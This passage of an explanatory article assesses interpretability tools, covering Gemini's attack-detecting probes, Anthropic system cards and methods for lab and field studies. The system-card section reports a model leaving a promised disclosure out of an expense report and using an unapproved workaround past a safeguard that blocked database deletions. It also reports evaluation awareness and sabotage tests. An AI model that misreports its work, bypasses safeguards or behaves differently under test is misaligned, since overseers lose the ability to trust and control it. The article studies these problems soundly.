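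The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues clean their data. The researchers used them to find that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, including brackets at the end, and then removed these differences. This made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned the formatting differences instead of harmfulness. But the researchers think they could have found the differences another way given more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods were about as good as autoencoders at finding such accidental patterns.

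These results from a fair comparison, along with similar ones from other groups, led the DeepMind team to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but they did not change a product. Outsiders can check much of the evidence because Gemma and the team's original autoencoders are public, but one of the test datasets was internal.

### Probes that watch Gemini

Google uses probes in its commercial language model, Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how they developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One alternative is to have another language model read every prompt, but this can double the cost of running the service. A probe adds very little cost because it reads activations that Gemini already computes.

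The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple linear probe averages its scores across all tokens, so a short attack can have almost no effect on the score of a long document. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 ask for help with an attack and score +5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is about −1, so a probe with a threshold of zero does not flag the prompt.

Taking the highest score instead gives +5 and catches the attack. But a long harmless prompt has 900,000 chances to produce one misleading token, and a single stray +5 would set off the alarm. The researchers' preferred probe averages each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. Ten tokens from the attack average +5, whereas one stray +5 among nine scores of −1 averages −0.4. (These scores are invented, and the real probe gives some of the ten tokens more weight than others.)

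| Method | Long harmless prompts it flagged | Long attacks it missed | AI-disguised attacks it missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Probe that takes the highest scores | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Preferred probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

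The overall error in the last column covers nine test sets, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The preferred probe's 2.64% is therefore not the share of attacks it misses. This weighting makes sense for a service with very few attackers among its users, but a probe can have a low overall error and still miss more than 40% of the attacks that another language model has disguised as part of a story.

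In Kramár and colleagues' main results, both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro have a lower error than the preferred probe. They state in one place that their probes perform better than language models, but elsewhere they call the performance comparable at a fraction of the cost, which fits these results better. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash. This combination had a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap.

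Training the probe on long prompts would also have worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The better design did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts.

The work led to a product decision, since Google now uses such probes in public versions of Gemini. It also used demanding baselines, namely earlier probes and language models. Outsiders can try the designs on other models, but they don't have Gemini's activations or the user traffic used in the tests. The error rates come from prepared test sets, so they don't show how many attackers the probes have stopped since Google introduced them.

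A probe like this uses Gemini's activations to raise an alarm. It doesn't help anyone understand the model, but nobody has to interpret a chart or choose what to investigate, so it avoids the difficulties that AuditBench's investigator had. It works only for a danger that people have already identified and collected examples of.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards include work with interpretability tools, some of it on evaluation awareness, the problem that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

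Barez and colleagues describe how Anthropic dealt with this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Researchers found a pattern in its activations that they could use to suppress its awareness of being in a test, and then examined how it behaved. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects in long audits and in honeypots, which are situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The tool was useful in practice because it changed how the company could test its model. However, a change in behaviour is hard to interpret by itself because steering may have side effects, such as the false confessions that honesty steering produced in AuditBench. Steering equally strongly in an unrelated direction would provide a useful baseline.

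Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, describes a more ambitious tool, a natural language autoencoder that turns the activations at each token into a short description in English. A Claude-based investigator used the tool to search transcripts of the model's work that Anthropic's monitoring systems had flagged as concerning. It looked for places where the model's activations didn't match its stated reasoning or contained more than it had written. Claude then sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed them. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model.

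In one example, Opus 5 had to audit expenses. It noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice, and wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The tool's descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt didn't mention a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total and didn't mention the overlap.

In another example, a safeguard stopped the model from deleting rows in a company's database. The model considered asking the user to run the deletion, then used a workaround without permission. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had already approved, but the transcript contained no approval.

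These are interesting leads, and they come from a model's own behaviour rather than a planted one. But Anthropic doesn't compare the tool with any simpler method in this part of the card. In the expense example, a careful reader could have seen from the text alone that the model promised an explanation and didn't give one. The tool adds a possible reason for the omission, but it is hard to know whether that reason is correct.

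We also can't tell how unusual the findings are. If the tool described a grader just as often in unflagged transcripts, those descriptions would explain little about the flagged ones. Anthropic could test this by giving some investigators only the transcripts and others the transcripts with the tool's descriptions, and by mixing in harmless cases.

This part of the card does not report that the tool led to any change to the model or any decision about its release. One finding was that the model's activations linked notes for future sessions with "self-preservation". Anthropic treats this as something to keep monitoring but not as a concern in itself.

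Another weakness is that the Claude models investigating Opus 5 may agree because they share assumptions, although human reviewers may have caught some of the resulting errors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, raises this objection about an earlier model, whose evaluators came largely from its own model family.

According to *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders to identify features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception, and used those features to monitor samples of the model's work during training. This may be consistent with DeepMind's results, because a feature that is too unreliable to classify every prompt could still help a reviewer find a few transcripts worth reading.

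### What outsiders can't check

Suppose an outside researcher doubts that Opus 5 was thinking about a grader. She can pay to use the finished model, but she gets only text. To repeat the analysis, she would need the transcript and the weights of the early version. To find out why the model might expect a grader, she would want to check how often similar tasks in its training data came with one. She could build the same kind of tool for an open model, but this wouldn't tell her whether Anthropic had interpreted Opus 5 correctly.

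Some claims also depend on internal records. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored inside the company. Nobody can verify that figure or see what the monitoring missed without the logs.

A few outsiders do get special access. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic gave a version to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute tested whether the model would sabotage research on AI safety, and could read the model's written reasoning in full. When the institute started the model partway through an act of sabotage, the model actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 cases (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Claude Mythos 5.

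This was an independent check of the model's behaviour, but the institute's published findings don't assess Anthropic's readings of the model's activations. The institute also warns that Opus 5 could tell the institute's tests from real use when asked to. It isn't clear whether a model can recognise a test and act on that knowledge without mentioning it in its written output. Reliable white-box tools could help answer this, but outsiders would need access to the activations to use them.

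Anyone with enough computing power can plant behaviours in Llama or try a probe on Gemma, but only Anthropic and Google can study how Claude and Gemini acquired faults in ordinary training, or give others the means to do so. The most realistic evidence about these tools therefore comes from companies that sell the models and choose what to publish. Apple's developers had a similar conflict of interest when they tested Symphony on their colleagues, but the stakes are higher when a study finds that a commercial model is safe.

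Companies sometimes publish disappointing results, as DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders. But those results reflected badly on a research method, and a company may be less willing to publish results that reflect badly on a product.

### Does a tool have to be useful now?

Smith and colleagues argue that if sparse autoencoders will help with difficult problems later, they should make something new possible today. Researchers should therefore choose a task that people care about for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and compare the tool with the best simple method. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly argues that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear whether the field is making progress. One failure doesn't prove much, because the task may not suit the tool. But Smith and colleagues think that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance,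 it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods.

This is a good argument against promoting a tool as useful when nobody has compared it with anything. It is a weaker argument for abandoning the tool, because the choice of task can decide the result. The harmful-intent task came with thousands of labelled examples, which a linear probe needs and an autoencoder doesn't. The main appeal of an autoencoder is that it might reveal things nobody thought to label. Auditing games test this more directly, and the results so far aren't encouraging. In AuditBench, autoencoders helped a lot with one model but hardly at all on average, and cleverly chosen prompts usually did better.

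Barez and colleagues contrast this pragmatic approach with what they call ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a model's computations completely. Its supporters argue that a partial understanding can't rule out a hidden danger. A probe trained to detect cyberattacks won't reveal other problems, and auditors who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places. If only a full understanding can rule out hidden dangers, a method might deserve years of work before it outperforms a probe on any task.

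Smith and colleagues accept part of this. They find it extremely hard to tell a method's fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and they note that a fairly small change in how researchers train autoencoders substantially reduced some known problems. They still want autoencoder research to focus on why the method fails at practical tasks rather than on improving the field's usual technical scores.

Basic research can still be tested in the meantime. Barez and colleagues describe a proposal by Gao (2025) to start with loose standards and tighten them as methods improve. One standard is whether somebody can use a feature's description to predict when the feature will activate. Another is whether the parts of a model that supposedly produce a behaviour are necessary and sufficient for it, which researchers can test by changing or removing those parts. These tests can show that an explanation is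 wrong without involving a practitioner or a product. A serious objection is that detailed analysis of the largest models is expensive and sometimes impossible, and most results so far come from small, controlled settings.

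## Comparing findings across settings

A controlled study might show that a tool helps practitioners find flaws, while a company's figures show that people who use the tool find fewer flaws than people who don't. Both results can be right, because practitioners who choose to use the tool may work on different models from those who don't.

### How a helpful tool can look harmful

A hypothetical company has 200 practitioners, each responsible for one model. Half of the models are easy to inspect and half are hard. An interpretability tool adds 20 percentage points to the share of flaws that practitioners find, whatever the model.

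| Invented figures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Easy models | 70% of flaws found | 90% |
| Hard models | 30% | 50% |

People with easy models see no need for the tool, so only those with hard models adopt it. Users then find 50% of their flaws and non-users find 70%, and the tool seems to do 20 points of damage:

50 − 70 = (50 − 30) + (30 − 70) = 20 − 40 = −20.

The comparison includes the tool's real effect of +20 points, but it also includes a 40-point gap, because hard models score lower than easy ones even without the tool.

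Random assignment removes the problem. If researchers give the tool to a random half of the people working on each kind of model, the group with the tool finds 70% of flaws on average (90% in easy models and 50% in hard ones). The group without it finds 50% (70% and 30%), so the difference is the correct 20 points.

If researchers can't assign the tool, they can compare people who examine the same model, or at least equally hard ones. On hard models, the comparison is 50% with the tool against 30% without it. But everyone in this company who examines a hard model uses the tool, so statistical adjustment can't recover the 30% figure. If only half of them had adopted it, the overall figures would still be misleading (50% for users, about 57% for everyone else), but comparing users with non-users on hard models would give the right answer.

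Self-selection can also make a tool look more effective than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on how AI affects people's performance, warns that early adopters tend to be more skilled or motivated than other people. If a company's best engineers try every new tool, the company may see good results even from tools that don't help.

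Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so they can still differ in small studies, and most studies of interpretability tools are small. If ten practitioners take part, five of them with hard models, chance could put four of those five in the tool group. That group would then find 58% of flaws and the other 62%, so the tool would look slightly harmful again. For studies with fewer than 500 people, the guidelines recommend sorting participants by characteristics such as expertise and then randomizing within each category. In a study on practitioners' own models, model difficulty would be an obvious characteristic to add.

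Two randomized studies can disagree as well. In a controlled session, nearly everyone opens the tool because a researcher has asked them to, but in a field trial researchers can only offer it. Suppose using the tool produces an average gain of 20 points. If half of the people offered it never open it, and those who do are otherwise typical, the average gain from offering it is 10 points. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know the effect of offering it, while its designer probably cares more about the effect of using it. Under the guidelines, researchers should report the two effects separately.

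The example also assumes that the tool helps equally everywhere, which is unlikely. Someone who built a model may already know most of what a chart shows, so they might gain only 5 points from it while a newcomer gains 20. Results can differ even between very similar settings, as they did in the two fraud-detection experiments.

### Three flaws out of how many?

Detection rates can be calculated for the invented company only because its flaw totals were also invented. If a practitioner finds three flaws in her own model, nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many flaws the model has. The 2020 census study's figure for the false ages isn't comparable, because it measures the share of people who noticed one flaw rather than the share of flaws that one person noticed.

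Researchers can measure a tool's relative improvement without knowing how many flaws a model contains. If people with the tool find six flaws on average, and people without it find four in the same model, the tool raises the number found by half whether the model contains 8 flaws or 80. In percentage points, the gain is 25 if the model contains 8 flaws and 2.5 if it contains 80. So researchers can't compare a relative improvement on a practitioner's own model, where the total is unknown, with a 20-point gain from a controlled study.

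They can also try to estimate the total. Ecologists do this for animals with a method called capture-recapture, which works equally well on paper for flaws. Two reviewers search the same model separately, and

estimated total = (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws they found and m is the number that both found. If one finds six, the other finds five and three are the same, the estimate is ten. The reasoning is that the second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws, so she probably found half of all of them.

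The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers will find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap between their lists (m) too large and the estimate too low. If both used the same tool, any flaw the tool can't display will be missing from both lists. The estimate is best treated as a rough minimum, and someone still has to check that the reported flaws are real.

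### What psychologists found

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether laboratory results hold elsewhere, and they have enough studies to check. *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman, 1999) compared laboratory and field results on topics such as aggression, leadership and memory. Across 38 pairs of effects, each effect averaged over many studies, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

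*Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies' results). After Mitchell removed one outlier, the overall correlation was almost the same, but there were large differences within the data.

| Laboratory effects compared | Correlation with field effects | Effects that reversed direction in the field |
|---|---|---|
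| All | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial-organizational psychology | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26% |
| Large effects | 0.83 | 3% |
| Medium effects | 0.56 | 6% |
| Small effects | 0.47 | 23% |

The 0.89 correlation for industrial-organizational psychology may not apply to practitioners using interpretability tools, even though that field studies people at work, because its results varied by topic. For research on leadership, Mitchell found a correlation of only 0.63 in meta-analyses by industrial-organizational psychologists, against 0.93 in those by social psychologists. Both figures come from ten or fewer pairs, so they may be partly due to chance, but they are a good reason not to choose a number from the table by its label alone.

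Laboratory and field effects can also differ in size even when they are highly correlated. If every field effect were half the laboratory effect, the correlation would still be 1. In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects were almost equal on average, at 0.17 each on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.18. The typical gap between the two settings was therefore about as large as the typical effect, so a single laboratory result is a weak guide to what will happen at work.

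The comparison could include only topics that enough people had studied in both settings for somebody to pool the results. Such topics are more likely to involve real effects, so the pairs were not a random sample of research. Mitchell also counted some comparisons between less and more realistic conditions, such as hypothetical and real offences in research on forgiveness, as comparisons between laboratory and field.

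In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2014) reanalysed social science experiments that researchers had run in parallel in the lab and the field. They found a rank correlation of 0.73, which measures how closely the order of the effects in the lab matched their order in the field. They warn that the ad hoc way researchers construct such pairs may distort this figure.

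Controlled and workplace findings on interpretability tools can't yet be correlated. That would require pairs of estimates of the same tool's effect, one from a controlled study and one from practitioners' normal work, each with a comparison group. The 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues provides something like the first estimate, but none of the observations at Facebook or Apple provides the second. If the tools have modest effects on performance, as several controlled studies suggest, Mitchell's results for small effects are probably the more relevant warning.

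### What usability researchers found

Usability research is closer to the subject because it tests software on the people meant to use it. In *Is It Worth the Hassle?*, Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues (2004) tested a handheld patient-record system with twelve nurses. Six used it in a laboratory furnished as part of a hospital ward, with students playing the patients. The other six used it during their morning work in a real hospital.

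Kjeldskov and colleagues found 36 usability problems in the laboratory and 23 in the hospital. Only one problem appeared in the hospital alone: some nurses weren't sure that the system had saved their data correctly, which is a bigger worry with real patients. The laboratory study took 34 hours of the researchers' time and the hospital study took 65. They concluded that the field study had added very little.

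However, the list of problems doesn't show how many nurses had each one. The system automatically changed what it displayed when a nurse entered another room. This confused all six nurses in the hospital but only one in the laboratory. The problem counts as found in both settings because it affected at least one nurse in each, but a designer with only the laboratory results might have dismissed it as one person's difficulty.

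The laboratory sessions found 97% of the 37 known problems and the hospital sessions found 62%, but the true detection rates may be lower because both settings may have missed some problems. Twenty-two problems appeared on both lists, so capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 36 × 23 / 22, or about 38, which would mean that the two settings together missed almost nothing. That estimate can't be taken at face value. Nobody in the hospital used the note-taking function, so its problems could not show up there. The hospital sessions lasted 15 minutes on average and the laboratory sessions 20 to 40, so neither could reveal problems that take weeks to appear. Some of the problems found only in the laboratory may also never trouble a nurse at work, and the researchers admit that their data can't settle this.

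The paper caused a long argument. Ten years later, *Was it Worth the Hassle?* (Kjeldskov and Skov, 2014), by two of the original researchers, reviewed 153 publications that had cited it. Sixteen compared laboratory and field tests, but none had repeated the original study. Some agreed with it. One tested 20 people in each setting and found no difference in the number of problems, but another tested people at a table and on a train and found additional problems on the train.

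Much of the disagreement came from what researchers called "the field". It could be a city centre at rush hour, the area just outside the research building or, in a paper whose title announced that field tests were worth the hassle, a warehouse at a technical school. Kjeldskov and Skov concluded that there was still no definite answer and that researchers should ask when and how to go into the field. They also argued for longer studies with less control, and against using the number of usability problems to compare methods. (They were reviewing replies to their own paper, but this is hardly a defence of it.)

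The 2004 result doesn't transfer well to interpretability tools, because the system was new to both groups of nurses. The settings differed in their surroundings and patients, and researchers can reproduce much of that in a laboratory with beds, a corridor and students acting as patients. For a practitioner, a large part of the difference between a supplied model and her own is the year she has spent working on hers, which a laboratory can't reproduce.

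### Designs that combine the settings

To learn whether a tool helps as much on people's own models as on supplied ones, researchers need a difference between two differences:

(own model with tool − own model without) − (supplied model with tool − supplied model without).

Estimating how much a tool's effect differs between settings takes many participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a strict threshold for new claims (p below 0.005) and planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 at that threshold requires about 170 people per group, or 340 in all. According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between conditions takes about four times as many, or more than 1,300 practitioners. Kaur and colleagues had 119 participants in five groups.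 A less strict threshold would reduce the number required, but it would still be larger than in existing studies.

Researchers can have each participant work on both a supplied model and her own. Differences between people then matter much less, and everyone can be scored on the same supplied model, which makes patterns across settings easier to find. If someone finds nothing in her own model but reads every chart of the supplied one correctly, misreading the charts is probably not the reason. The researchers still need access to her model, and the session gets much longer (the weight-of-evidence study took 1.7 hours with one model). Half of the participants should start with their own model so that practice doesn't favour either one.

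Her own model may also simply be harder than the supplied one. Two colleagues could solve this by swapping models, as in this invented example in which both use the tool throughout:

| Flaws found | Ana's model | Ben's model |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 |

Ana and Ben find 11 flaws in total in their own models and 7 in each other's. The same two people examined the same two models each time, so neither skill nor difficulty explains the gap, and familiarity seems to help them find about two more flaws per model. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many flaws the models have. The data can stay inside the company, but Ana and Ben need permission to see each other's records, and close colleagues may already know each other's models too well to count as newcomers. A real study would need many such pairs, including some working without the tool if the study aims to measure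 what the tool adds.

Researchers can test a practitioner on a model she knows, and still know what she should find, by planting a flaw in a copy of her own model. At a bank, for example, they could copy the training data, change some customers' ages to the average and retrain the model. Software testers use a related technique, called error seeding, to estimate how many real errors remain. If a practitioner finds four of five planted flaws and also eight real ones, she has probably found about 80% of the real flaws, which suggests there are ten in total. This estimate assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier, it overstates the share of real flaws she has found.

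This design makes the access problem worse, because somebody has to alter the data as well as look at it. A colleague who knows the data would be the best person to alter it, since this would help protect confidentiality and make the flaw believable. The altered copy must never get into real use. The participant could also find the flaw by comparing the copy with the original, perhaps without meaning to cheat. She will search harder than usual if researchers tell her to expect a planted flaw, but not telling her is deception, which the guidelines allow only with ethics approval and a debriefing afterwards.

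When confidentiality is the main obstacle, the tool can run on the company's own computers and export only logs that the company has agreed to share. These might record which type of chart a practitioner opened, how long it stayed open, and whether she trained a new version of the model that week, but not feature names or customer records. Mobile computing researchers have run similar studies without being present. Kjeldskov and Skov describe one in which 30 police officers used a notification system for four months while the researchers collected logs and questionnaires. However, logs don't record what people were thinking, so when a chart stays open for ten minutes, the practitioner may have found something important or may have left her desk.

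Random assignment makes logs much more informative. A training platform could show the link to a tool for a random half of new models and record what happened to both halves. However, someone with the tool may pass on what she learned to a teammate without it, which shrinks the measured difference. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole teams, but twelve teams of ten people then provide only twelve units to randomize instead of 120.

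Sites with different data can take part in one study if practitioners all answer the same questions about their own models, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a certain feature increased. Software at each site can find the correct answers by running the model, so a bank and a hospital can both score their staff and export only the number of correct answers. Researchers then need less access to each site and can more easily look for patterns across sites, though somebody still has to make the tool work with each type of data.

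The questions will be harder at some sites than at others, so raw scores aren't comparable. Researchers should compare people with and without the tool at each site, then average the differences. The guidelines therefore ask every study to report its group sizes, means and standard deviations. Questions with automatic answers test only whether people understand the model's behaviour. To test whether people recognise a fault in it, researchers have to ask broader questions, such as what people changed after using the tool. Interviews at one company found similar challenges across varied tasks, so broad questions can produce comparable answers, but they are harder to score.

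A team can also run its studies in stages, starting with a supplied model and moving to a workplace only if the tool does well. Good early results can help it get permission, as they did at BMW. A realistic simulation could come in between. Kjeldskov and Skov, in *Studying Usability In Sitro*, use "in sitro" for controlled, high-fidelity simulations of the real world. In such a simulation for an interpretability tool, participants might clean the data and train the model themselves over several days, so that they know it fairly well before the test begins.

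Staged studies are slow, and the tool or the models may have changed by the time the last stage begins. They can also lead researchers to reject a good tool too early. For example, a chart that is useful only to someone who remembers why a column is in the data will fail when tested with newcomers and never reach the people it could help. It would make sense to let a few practitioners try the tool on their own models before the controlled study as well as after it.

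### Saying how far a result applies

Many disagreements between findings from different settings would be easier to resolve if papers stated exactly what they had tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template sentence for researchers to fill in with the people, the task, what the researchers assigned, the size of the effect with a confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. The template ends by stating that any broader claim needs more evidence. According to the guidelines, researchers whose claim doesn't fit the template may be claiming too much.

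The finding of the 2024 experiment should be stated roughly as follows, with a confidence interval: among people recruited online who rated their own machine-learning experience at 2 out of 7 or higher, those given SHAP charts of a supplied census model scored about 17 points lower on five questions in one session than those who had to get explanations by writing code or using hints. This is much narrower than the claim that interpretability tools make practitioners less accurate. Stating the comparison in full also makes it easier to notice the role of hints and that the two groups used different models.

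The guidelines also recommend that researchers name the design, population, tool and comparison in the title, describe the setting and how closely participants were supervised, and state where the findings should not be applied. For population, they recommend reporting subject expertise and AI literacy. Studies of interpretability tools should also report whose model it was and how long the participants had worked with it. If papers routinely included these details, it would be harder to cite the 2020 census study as evidence about people's own workflows.

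Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves research, a limitation stated in the document. The guidelines also leave out observational studies, which provide nearly everything we know about practitioners working on their own models. Such studies can still state the scope of a finding without giving an effect size. For Symphony, the statement might be that one practitioner at Apple, in a one-hour session with charts chosen by the tool's developers, found images that were in both the training data and the test data. A reader can then see that the tool can reveal such duplicates and that nobody measured how often it does.
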